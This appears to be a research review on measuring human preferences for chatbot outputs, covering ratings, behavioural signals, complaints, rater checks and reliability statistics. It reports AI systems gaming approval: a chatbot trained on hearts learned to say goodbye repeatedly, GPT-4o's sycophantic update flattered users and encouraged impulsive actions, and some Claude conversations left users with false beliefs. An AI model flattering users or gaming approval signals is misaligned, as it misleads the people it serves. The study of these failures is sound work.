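People were especially likely to skip the later parts of answers, and de Langis and colleagues think this may have been to save effort. Stopping early can be reasonable, for example when the first paragraph already shows that the answer is off topic. But a rater who stops early can also miss a mistake near the end and quickly choose the worse answer. All the methods that use decision time would treat that quick choice as a sign of a strong preference. A reading record would at least show that the rater never uncovered the sentence with the mistake.

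## Deployed systems: approval ratings and what users do next

Participants in MultiPref and PreferRead had to judge every pair they saw, but people who use a deployed chatbot want to get something done and mostly ignore its rating buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) covers nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 developers in the sample sent about 36,000 messages and rated about 200 of the replies, or 0.6 per cent. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that users of Meta's chatbot put a heart on about 0.1 per cent of its messages. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 per cent of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This higher figure doesn't show that people rate more often, because it is a share of users,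 whereas the Google and Meta figures are shares of replies.

Such low rates matter more because users choose which replies to rate, rather than rating a random selection. Suppose nine out of ten replies please the user. If pleased users press thumbs-up 0.5 per cent of the time and displeased users press thumbs-down 4.5 per cent of the time, the ratings split evenly. If displeased users then lose interest in rating and press thumbs-down only 3 per cent of the time, the thumbs-up share rises to 60 per cent, although the replies are no better.

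Hearts also partly reflect the topic and the point in the conversation. Han and colleagues found that hearts were concentrated in personal writing, recommendations and conversations where people bonded with the chatbot, and that users often gave one as they said goodbye.

### What users do without rating

Companies can also log what users do with a reply, and this covers far more people. But each action has at least two plausible explanations.

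| Action | If the reply was good | If the reply was poor |
|---|---|---|
| Copying it | The user wants to use it | The user wants to check it or show someone the mistake |
| Regenerating it | The user wants a second version to choose from | The user wants to replace it |
| Rephrasing the request | The reply helped the user see what to ask | The chatbot misunderstood |
| Leaving | The user has what they need | The user gave up |
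| Returning | Earlier replies were useful | The problem remains, or the user has no alternative |

Search engine developers learned a lot from clicks, but Chang and colleagues point out that chatbot users rarely click on links, and that it is unclear what their clicks mean. Code completion provides a clearer signal because the programmer either accepts a suggestion or doesn't, but a chat about code may not contain a suggestion to accept.

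In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) compared users' actions with their private opinions. They asked 1,058 people to chat with a language model about tasks of their own choosing and to write notes, hidden from the model, on what they thought of its replies. About 24 per cent of the noted reactions expressed dissatisfaction, yet users retried an earlier request in only 2.9 per cent of their messages. People mostly carried on with the task whatever they had thought of the reply. The researchers found 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction in the notes and 450 in the messages from the same conversations. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that writing notes may have sharpened people's opinions, so the gap could be smaller in ordinary use.

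Long conversations are also hard to interpret. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, those with positive sentiment six, and neutral ones four. Nam and colleagues suggest using length as a sign of trouble. But a longer conversation also gives the user more chances to say something positive or negative, which may be why the positive conversations were longer than the neutral ones.

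Mouse movements might help predict which answers people prefer. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers, and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. Models that used only the text correctly predicted which of two answers a worker preferred about 55 per cent of the time, and adding the mouse and gaze records raised this to 64 per cent. These figures probably overstate the gain, because the researchers chose the 50 most useful measurements from all the data, including the 695 pairs they used to test the predictions. The mouse followed the eyes closely only on longer answers, where people had to scroll.

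Users' approval is only weakly linked to whether they come back, which is closer to what a company wants to know. Han and colleagues found that users who gave hearts to 10 percentage points more of the replies on their first day had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. If half of users would otherwise return, this difference means about 52 per cent would. At Google, the sentiment of developers' messages correlated at 0.15 with whether they used the assistant in the following month. People who already like chatbots may both praise them and return, so neither result shows that better replies brought anyone back.

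### Complaints in the next message

A user who writes "you left out the delivery costs" has given feedback without pressing a button. The user states the problem deliberately, but does so to get a better reply, so the message falls between a rating and a purely behavioural signal. Such messages are much more common than ratings. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the developers' messages and found sentiment, mostly negative, in about 8 per cent of them.

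Only 32 of about 200 rated replies allowed a direct comparison between the thumbs rating and the sentiment of the user's next message. In those cases, the two agreed more often than chance would predict (p < 0.01), corresponding to a correlation of about 0.5. This is encouraging, but for most ratings the next message was neutral or there was none, so one can seldom be used to check the other.

Two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with the classifier on 85 per cent of negative messages, 75 per cent of neutral ones and 69 per cent of positive ones. If the 75 per cent refers to messages the classifier had called neutral, it missed sentiment in about 19 per cent of all messages, more than twice the share in which it detected sentiment.

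Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, define feedback more broadly, including rephrased requests and questions asking for missing information. They labelled just over 100 conversations by hand, from Chatbot Arena and a second public collection called WildChat. In longer conversations, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise. A polite request for more detail counts as negative feedback by this definition but could count as neutral in the Google study, so the two rates aren't comparable. A small language model detected only 36 per cent of the feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained no feedback.

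In the Chatbot Arena data, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than randomly chosen ones. Many came from people who were trying to get the model to break its safety rules and praised it to encourage more harmful answers. A system trained to repeat whatever users praised would also learn from those conversations.

Users who complain can at least explain what went wrong. Liu and colleagues used a stronger model to rewrite replies that users had complained about, then trained a model on the rewrites. Including the complaint helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex questions. They also had a reward model compare rewrites made with the complaint to fresh answers made without it. The reward model chose the rewrite in 48 per cent of cases when given the complaint, but in only 19 per cent when not.

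Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that this kind of scoring hides the value of complaints. They had a language model plant errors in good answers and write feedback on each error, then asked that model and a smaller one to improve the answers with or without the feedback. They repeated the test with real users' complaints. The table shows how often the revised answer addressed the problem, as judged by a language model that had been told the problem.

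| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then selected cases where only the answer written with feedback solved the problem. A language model comparing the two answers without seeing the feedback should always have preferred the one that solved it. With real complaints as feedback, it did so in 34 per cent of cases for the larger model and 54 per cent for the smaller one.

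The results with planted errors are more reliable than those with real complaints. People who checked a sample with planted errors largely agreed with the verdicts on whether the answer had solved the problem (0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement). For real complaints, agreement was only 0.24, so some of the comparing model's apparent mistakes may come from wrong verdicts. An answer to a real complaint also counted as successful if it did what the user had asked, which is easier for a model that has read the request.

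Don-Yehiya and colleagues used only complaints that would apply to anyone who asked the same question, which excluded about half of them. For example, one user asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Training on that complaint would skew a reward model that pools everyone's preferences, but a system adapting to that one user would need it.

### When a company trains on approval

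Han and colleagues tested what happens when approval becomes a training target. They trained a model to predict which replies would receive a heart, and its predictions were accurate at first. Across ten versions of Meta's chatbot not trained directly for hearts, the predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. The researchers then trained the chatbot with this score as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions.

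| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | Heavy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The increase of 28 per cent amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The model learned to say goodbye, which may account for some of them. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have received one. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in several replies in a row, mostly when the user's messages were unclear. Both new versions also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the original.

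The moderate version's gain of about 10 per cent is less certain than its p-value of 0.034 suggests, because the calculation treats every message as if it came from a different person. The gain of 28 per cent is too large for this to matter much. The test measured hearts but not whether people came back. Before the training, hearts were associated with slightly higher retention, but that link may not hold for a chatbot that gets hearts by ending conversations.

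In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, in a type of test that tracks thumbs ratings, choices between two replies and patterns of use. The results suggested that people liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

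People may rate a flattering reply highly, choose it over another and keep chatting because it is pleasant to read, so all three measures can rise even if the model is no better. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The case is weaker evidence about the ratings themselves, because OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, and it says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. The case also doesn't show that expert testers are generally more reliable than users. OpenAI has not published how often its testers disliked a model that later proved to be fine, so we can't tell how much weight their doubts deserve.

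### Approval before the consequences

Users can also approve of a reply before they know what it will lead to. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the researchers work. They looked for ones that could lead users to believe something false, leave a moral judgement to the chatbot, or let it make personal decisions for them. In one common pattern, users asked Claude to write messages to a partner or relative and seemed to send them unchanged. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

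The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. In a smaller number, the text suggested that the harm had already happened. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more positive ratings than average, and most of the users the researchers describe still held those beliefs. Users who had acted on the chatbot's advice against their own values gave ratings well below average.

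This fits the idea that a rating reflects what the user knows at the time. Someone who still believes in a conspiracy has no reason to mark the chatbot down, while someone whose message has just ended a relationship does. But the researchers identified harmful actions partly by looking for expressions of regret, so lower ratings in that group are unsurprising.

The higher ratings for risky conversations could also have other causes. People who ask a chatbot what to do may be more generous raters, or they may be pleased to get what they asked for. The pattern was similar across subjects, so it isn't just that people rate conversations about relationships more highly than those about code. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. Many of the flagged conversations may also have done no harm, since the researchers were measuring the potential for it.

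Training on preferences doesn't necessarily make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues generated several replies to each of 360 invented requests and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best. The share of risky replies changed little. That reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so the result doesn't show what training on raw thumbs ratings would do.

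### Engagement and stated preference

Social media companies have long had to decide whether to trust what people do or what they say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared three ways of choosing tweets: Twitter's own ranking, which favoured tweets likely to get a response; newest first; and a ranking based on what users said they wanted to see. In Twitter's internal tests, people had stayed on the site longer with its ranking than with newest first. Yet that ranking did not serve users' stated preferences, especially for political tweets. It also showed more tweets that were emotional, partisan or hostile to the other political side than either alternative did.

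One reading is that people act on impulse but give their considered judgement when asked. For example, someone may read an angry argument to the end and later wish they hadn't. A company that chooses what to show by time spent reading would then show them more arguments like it.

The opposite reading is that people describe the tastes they would like to have. A person who asks for serious news but reads celebrity gossip every evening may enjoy the gossip and be embarrassed to say so. Statements can also be careless or polite. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), people were more lenient when they scored a chatbot than when they described it in an interview, and the two assessments were only weakly related. A language model had scored the interviews, so its scoring may explain part of the mismatch.

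The Twitter results fit both readings, because they show that people's behaviour differs from their stated preferences, but not which of the two people would stand by later. Stated preferences aren't automatically wiser. The researchers warn that ranking posts by them could show people more posts that reinforce what they already believe.

With chatbots, it is more useful to know how much time and thought went into a signal than whether it is a statement or behaviour. Pressing thumbs-up is a statement, but it takes a second and can be as impulsive as a click, whereas people may think carefully before cancelling a subscription after a month, which is behaviour. To decide whether to trust people's statements or their behaviour, a company could let them switch between the ranking they asked for and one based on their clicks, and see which they still used after several weeks. It would have reason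 to trust their statements if they kept the ranking they had asked for despite spending less time on the site, and their behaviour if they soon went back to the click-based ranking and were still glad of it later.

### Random assignment and later outcomes

Usage logs can't show whether a type of reply causes people to approve or return, because the people who receive it may differ from those who don't. Random assignment solves this problem, so the extra hearts in Meta's randomised test can be attributed to the new versions. But it doesn't remove the bias that arises because users choose whether to rate. If a cheerful chatbot makes contented users more willing to press the heart, hearts will increase even if the number of contented users doesn't.

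Even with random assignment, researchers also need a later outcome to tell whether approval was justified. That outcome must not depend on the rating or the amount of use. It could be whether the code still worked a week later or whether the user regretted sending the message. In its test, Meta randomised users but reported no such outcome, while Anthropic's study included a later outcome only when users happened to mention it in the same conversation.

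In a 2025 trial of AI coding tools, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks and measured how long they took. The trial tested how well developers judged their own speed, not ratings that steer a system. Developers believed that AI had made them faster, but METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that tasks took about 20 per cent longer with AI. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18 per cent for returning developers and 4 per cent for new ones, but both 95 per cent intervals include increases of up to 9 per cent. METR considers these estimates unreliable because developers avoided the experiment or kept some tasks out of it, and it thinks the true gain could be much higher for the missing developers and tasks. According to the blogger Dubach, 30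 to 50 per cent of developers withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. In METR's May 2026 survey, people reported a median speed-up of three times. METR's own staff, who may have had the earlier trial in mind, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work.

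## How to run a cross-check

Developers in METR's trial believed that AI had made them faster, but timing their work showed that it hadn't. There is no such direct measure of whether a rater really prefers one summary to another, so an evaluator who wants to check stated preferences has to plan the evidence before the session starts, by timing each step separately, repeating some questions and adding pairs where the better output is already clear.

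### What to record and what to ask

Decision time is most useful when the log splits it into reading, choosing and explaining. The interface can hold back the answer buttons until the rater has opened both summaries, record the first and last clicks on an answer, and ask for reasons on the next page. MultiPref recorded only one total for the three combined. The split isn't perfect, because a rater may decide while reading and then click at once. The evaluator should also keep the total and, where possible, record which sentences the rater read, as PreferRead did with blurred text.

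The log should also show when the rater switches to another window. Rzeszotarski and Kittur (2011), in *Instrumenting the Crowd*, recorded clicks, typing, scrolling, mouse movements and pauses on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In one task, workers spent 73 seconds on average, but the marketplace's timings were off by 21 seconds on average, probably because some people accepted a task and left it open. In 15 of the 200 submissions for that task, the browser sent no events, so a missing log isn't evidence against a worker. Workers could choose whether to upload their logs, which is sensible because a script that records keystrokes can pick up private information.

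Raters need four answer options: left is better, right is better, equally good, and "I don't know". Those who pick a side can then rate how strong their preference is. Without a tie button, raters record some ties as "I don't know", as happened in the six-interface study. The instructions should explain the difference between a tie and "I don't know" with examples, such as two summaries that differ by a comma and two where one is shorter and the other more complete. Raters can answer a separate question about whether either output is good enough to use.

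### Repeats and planted pairs

A session of 60 comparisons could contain 40 ordinary pairs, 12 repeats and eight pairs planted by the evaluator. The evaluator should pick the repeats at random, leave at least ten other pairs between each repeat and its original, and swap left and right in half of the repeats. A rater who always clicks on the left will agree with their earlier answer on all six repeats with the same sides, and on none of the six with swapped sides. Without the swaps, this rater would look perfectly consistent. The interface also has to show the stored text for repeats, because a language model given the same settings can write a different summary.

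Twelve repeats are too few to measure one person's consistency. Someone who gives the same answer on nine of them has a rate of 75 per cent, but the 95 per cent interval runs from below 50 to above 90 per cent. Fifty raters would provide 600 repeats, enough for a good estimate of how consistent people are on the task.

Two of the planted pairs can be identical texts, so the right answer is a tie. In each of the other six, one text can contain a fault that clearly breaks the instructions, such as a wrong name or date. Someone who clicks left or right at random has an 11 per cent chance of getting at least five of the six right. A rater who catches each fault 95 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance. Half of the faults should come near the end of the text, to catch people who read only the opening.

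Planted pairs can also show whether decision time reflects preference strength in the task. If three of the faults are serious and three are minor, and the texts are equally long, raters should choose faster when the fault is serious. If the raters' pooled times show no such difference, the evaluator has no good reason to treat speed as a sign of preference strength. The planted answers should not go to the optimiser, because its settings didn't cause the faults. For photos, where most differences are a matter of taste, the evaluator may have to use only identical copies and a few pictures that are almost black.

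### Comparing times and fixing the exclusion rules

The evaluator should compare response times only within one rater and among texts of similar length, as Kaufmann and colleagues did in their analysis of MultiPref. They also suggest grouping answers by session, which helps when people speed up with practice. A simple method is to work out each rater's usual time for a given text length and stage of the session, then record whether each answer was faster or slower than that, but not by how much, so that one long interruption doesn't dominate the result.

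The evaluator should write down the exclusion rules before collecting the data. Ou and colleagues based their minimum times on a pilot study. They also required a 95 per cent approval rate on the recruitment site and a stated age within five years of the one in the person's profile. Other researchers can apply these rules to the same data, even though the rules may be too strict or too loose. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, by contrast, removed 151 of 972 judgements for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or "other abnormal annotator behaviors". Almost any answer could fall into that last category unless researchers define it in advance.

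An evaluator who tries several speed limits after seeing the results may unintentionally choose the one that gives the neatest answer. To guard against this, the evaluator can report how many people each rule removed from each interface, and also give the results with everyone included.

### How well behaviour predicts quality

Most evidence on screening raters by their behaviour comes from tasks with right answers. Rzeszotarski and Kittur asked workers to find nouns in a list, tag images, or answer questions about a passage. They then trained models to predict the quality of each submission from the behaviour log alone.

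| Task | Submissions | Pass or cheating predicted correctly | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding nouns | 185 | 83.2% (pass or fail) | 62.7% | 0.33 |
| Tagging images | 114 | 93.0% (cheating or not) | 85.1% | 0.59 |
| Reading comprehension | 63 | – | – | 0.26 |

The result for nouns looks strong partly because of the task. Workers ticked the nouns and left other words blank, so someone who ticked almost nothing was bound to fail, and the number of clicks was almost enough to predict who failed. When the researchers left out clicks and ticked boxes, the model was still right 78.3 per cent of the time.

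The test also allowed the same workers to appear in both the training and test data. Only 21 workers made the 185 submissions, and each worker's quality was fairly stable. Giving the model the identity of the worker behind each submission raised the correlation with quality from 0.33 to 0.89. A model could therefore do well by learning individual workers' habits, without learning anything that applies to new workers.

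Goyal, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Your Behavior Signals Your Reliability*, tested their models on workers the models had never seen. The 106 workers in the study judged whether web pages were relevant to a search topic, and the researchers compared 3,984 of these judgements with those of experts. The best behaviour-only model correctly predicted whether a new worker's judgement was right 68.8 per cent of the time, while always guessing "right" would have scored 65.6 per cent. A decision tree similar to the one from 2011 scored only 60.4 per cent.

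Behaviour seemed more useful for weighting judgements. When Goyal and colleagues gave more weight to judgements that the model predicted were reliable, the combined verdicts were right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for a majority vote. But weighting can't change the verdict on a page with only one judgement, which was the situation in 1,170 of the 2,294 cases. If the researchers scored all the cases, accuracy on those with several judgements must have risen by about 14 points, a surprisingly large gain for such a weak predictor. Excluding more of the doubtful judgements lowered accuracy, because it left more pages with a single judgement.

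They also simulated using behaviour to decide when to ask another worker. This gave 67.4 per cent accuracy with 3,626 judgements, compared with 66.2 per cent for a majority vote with all 3,984. The reduction is modest, but this use suits a weak signal because a false alarm adds only one extra judgement.

When people rate outputs to their own taste, there is no expert answer to predict. The closest substitute is whether the rater gives the same answer when asked again. An evaluator can train a model to predict this consistency from the rater's behaviour, but should not expect it to do better than these models did on tasks with right answers.

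Neither study tested raters who hand the work to a language model. Rzeszotarski and Kittur suggested looking for automated respondents whose behaviour varies too little, but a program could add random pauses and mouse movements. A rater who switches windows and copies text may have asked a chatbot which summary was better, or may only have looked up a name. In the comprehension task, many successful workers had pasted their short answer from the passage, so a rule against pasting would have removed good work. Planted faults wouldn't expose these raters either, since a capable model would find the faults. An evaluator could have some raters work under observation and compare their answers with those of raters working alone.

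### Sincere raters who are fast

Excluding raters who answer too quickly can remove the people who know most about the task. In the expertise study by Ou and colleagues, experienced raters were faster than novices with photos and 3D models, so a time cutoff based on a pilot study with novices could exclude them.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. One hundred people compare summary A with summary B, which contains a false date. Twenty are experts who spot the mistake, and 18 of them choose A. Sixty read carefully but don't know the right date, and they split evenly. The other 20 click at random and also split evenly.

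| Raters included | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 58% |
| Sincere raters only | 60% |
| Slow raters only | 50% |

The random clickers move the result by two points. A speed limit that removes all the fast raters moves it ten points from the sincere figure, because it also removes the experts. It is better to check the fast raters with planted pairs and exclude only those who miss the planted faults, because experts who answer in two seconds will still find them.

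Excluding the fastest answers also makes it harder to test whether speed is related to stated strength, because the remaining times vary less, which usually weakens the correlation.

### Why good measures can correlate weakly

Even two valid measures of the same preference may correlate weakly when each contains a lot of random error. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, explain this using reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that comes from real differences:

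$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\text{real variance}}{\text{real variance}+\text{error variance}}$$

If the errors in two measures are independent, the correlation that researchers can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_x R_y}$$

where $R_x$ and $R_y$ are the two reliabilities. Suppose a rater's stated preference strength and speed would correlate at 0.6 without error. If their reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about 0.33, because the square root of 0.30 is 0.55. Researchers can also divide by 0.55 to get from the observed value back to 0.6.

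Averaging repeated measurements reduces the error. A reliability of 0.5 means that the real variance and the error variance are equal. If the rater judges each pair four times and the errors are independent, the average has a quarter of the error variance, and its reliability rises to 0.8. The observed correlation would then be about 0.42. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* shows the same effect in real data. With only part of the data from each task, reliability fell and the correlations between tasks tended to be too low.

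Reliability also depends on what the evaluator is comparing. Dang and colleagues use the example of naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. Nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount, so the effect is easy to reproduce but doesn't distinguish well between people. An optimiser can create a similar problem by proposing increasingly similar summaries. The real differences between pairs shrink while the error stays the same, so stated strength and speed may correlate less in later rounds even if the rater is just as careful.

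A measure that is poor at comparing people may still track changes within one person. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which people repeatedly took a short self-restraint test. Changes in a person's score predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, but differences between people's scores did not predict who snacked. This supports comparing a rater's decision times with that same rater's other times.

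Measurement error explains only part of the weak correlation between questionnaires and behavioural tests. Across several traits, including self-control, empathy and creativity, the average correlations were 0 to 0.20, and correcting for low reliability did not always raise them much. Dang and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of measure capture different things. Empathy tests measure how well people can read others when they try, while questionnaires record how people say they usually behave. Similarly, a stated preference reflects the rater's judgement of the output, while decision time also depends on how hard that judgement was to reach.

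Behaviour is not always the better guide. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that, among students in low-income French schools, questionnaires predicted related outcomes better than a behavioural task did. If a rater's decision time conflicts with what they say, the decision time may well be the misleading measure.

The correction can produce impossible correlations above 1 if the estimated reliabilities are too low. For example, an observed correlation of 0.33 with two reliabilities of 0.3 gives a corrected correlation of 1.1. The correction also assumes independent errors, so it enlarges any part of the observed correlation that comes from a shared misreading.

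### Testing more than one preference

A single correlation between stated strength and speed is hard to interpret, because every score reflects both the trait and the method, and one correlation can't separate them. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, recommend measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table.

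In one example, a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates had probably judged whether they liked a child more than they had judged either quality, so the 0.74 correlation is weak evidence that polite children are honest.

An evaluator of summaries could ask raters which of two summaries is more accurate and, separately, which one reads better. For each question, the log would provide a stated strength and a speed, adjusted for the rater and the length of the text. The correlations might look like this (invented data, with reliabilities in brackets):

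| | Strength, accuracy | Strength, style | Speed, accuracy | Speed, style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength, accuracy | (0.80) | | | |
| Strength, style | 0.45 | (0.75) | | |
| Speed, accuracy | 0.33 | 0.15 | (0.50) | |
| Speed, style | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 | (0.50) |

Strength and speed correlate at 0.33 for accuracy and 0.30 for style. The strength of one preference correlates with the speed of the other at only 0.15 and 0.12, so speed does contain some information about the particular preference. But the two strengths correlate at 0.45 and the two speeds at 0.40, so measurements that share a method correlate more than measurements of the same preference. An evaluator who had asked only about accuracy would have missed this.

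Raters who like a summary's style may also call it more accurate, which would raise the correlation between the strengths. The speeds may be correlated because the adjustment for length did not fully remove reading time. More accurate summaries may also tend to have better style, which would raise both correlations. Campbell and Fiske also check whether the traits relate to each other in the same pattern under every method, but this check needs at least three traits to be informative.

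Reliability is agreement between very similar methods, while validity is agreement between very different ones. Asking the same question again tests reliability, but a rater can give the same answer both times because they misunderstood the task in the same way.

### One rater, worked through

The data in this example are invented. Ana judges pairs of news summaries. Once she has opened both summaries, the interface shows the answer buttons and records how long she then takes to choose.

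| Pair | Words | First answer | Choosing time | Ana's usual time at that length | Later check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | Left much better | 2 s | 6 s | Same choice with sides swapped |
| 2 | 105 | Right much better | 15 s | 6 s | Same choice, in 3 s |
| 3 | 115 | Tie | 14 s | 6 s | "I don't know", even after a small improvement to one summary |
| 4 | 210 | Left slightly better | 11 s | 10 s | None |
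| 5 | 100 | Left much better | 2 s | 6 s | Chose the other summary |

Ana's answer to pair 1 is easy to interpret. She answered quickly, stated a strong preference and repeated it when the options switched sides, so a habit of clicking on the left can't explain her answer.

Pair 2 looks like a mismatch, because she took more than twice her usual time over a strong preference. The reading record shows that she went back to the article before choosing, and she mentioned a wrong name in her explanation. When the pair came up again, she needed only three seconds. She probably spent the extra time checking the name, so the evaluator can keep the answer as a strong preference.

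Ana was slow to call pair 3 a tie, and she gave a different answer when the pair was repeated. The evaluator then cut ten unnecessary words from one summary. Ana preferred the new version to the old one but still couldn't say whether it was better than the other summary. This suggests that she lacks a preference between the two summaries, not that she judges them equally good, so the optimiser should not be trained to treat them as equal.

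Ana took 11 seconds on pair 4, which is close to the ten or so she usually takes over texts of that length. Her other times were shorter, but those texts were half as long.

On pair 5, Ana's speed and stated strength agreed, but both were misleading. The reading record shows that she hadn't reached the last sentence of the left summary, which contained a false date. She noticed the false date the second time and changed her mind.

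Suppose Ana stated a preference on 36 of the 40 ordinary pairs, and her stated strength correlated with her speed at 0.33, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0 to 0.59. If the reliabilities estimated from her repeated pairs are 0.6 and 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.6. But she repeated only 12 pairs, so those estimates are uncertain. If both reliabilities were really 0.8, the corrected correlation would be 0.41, and if both were 0.4, it would be 0.83. The evaluator should estimate the reliabilities from all the raters together and treat Ana's own correlation as a rough guide, less informative about her answers than the individual checks.

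### Patterns and what to check next

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, strong preference | One output is clearly better; the rater read only the beginning; the rater favours one side of the screen | Look at the reading record and repeat with sides swapped |
| Slow, strong preference | The deciding detail came late; the rater checked a fact; something interrupted the rater; the stated strength is too high | Look at window switches and ask again |
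| Fast tie | The outputs are nearly identical; the rater is saving effort | See how much the texts differ and show a planted fault |
| Slow tie | The outputs are close in quality; the rater has no settled preference | Repeat the pair, then slightly improve one output |
| Frequent "I don't know" | The task is unclear; the rater lacks the necessary knowledge; there is no tie button; skipping saves work | Ask for a reason and compare with other raters on the same pairs |
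| Many moves, but the order ends as it began | The rater tried other orders and returned; dragging is awkward; the rater moves items while thinking | Look at the sequence of moves and let the rater enter the order as numbers |

The evaluator should also repeat a random sample of the answers that look normal, for comparison. If the evaluator repeats only suspicious answers and people change 30 per cent of them, that could be the usual rate for the task. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 80 per cent agreement, the evaluator needs about 80 repeats in each group, so this test has to combine answers from many raters.

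### When to ask again, reduce the weight or change the interface

A single mismatch is a reason to repeat the question. The repeat should look like any other question, because a rater who notices that an answer is in doubt may change it to please the evaluator. If the two answers differ, the interface can show both at the end of the session, with a question about which one the rater stands by. The rater may say that the first answer was a slip, that their standards changed or that they wanted to see both styles again, and the log doesn't show which of these reasons applies.

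It makes sense to give less weight to raters who often contradict their own answers or miss planted faults. When questions have a right answer and raters' errors are independent, the best weight for a rater's vote is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the rater's chance of being right. A rater who is right 90 per cent of the time should then count about 2.6 times as much as one right 70 per cent of the time. In a system that adapts to one person, the equivalent is to set a higher noise level in the optimiser for that person's less reliable answers.

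For matters of taste, each rater's weight should depend on whether their own ratings are consistent. Weighting by agreement with the majority would reduce the influence of people whose preferences are unusual but stable.

When many raters show the same mismatch in one format, the interface is the more likely cause. To test this, the evaluator can randomly give half of the raters a changed version. For example, if raters move items less often when they enter numbers instead of dragging, then dragging caused at least some of the extra moves.

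When carelessness is rare, even a fairly good warning sign flags mostly sincere answers. Suppose 5 per cent of answers are careless, and a mismatch occurs in 60 per cent of careless answers and 15 per cent of sincere ones. Of every 1,000 answers, the evaluator would flag 30 careless ones and about 143 sincere ones, so more than four out of five flagged answers would be sincere. Refusing to pay for flagged answers would punish mostly honest work, and raters who learned of the rule could avoid it by waiting a few seconds before clicking.
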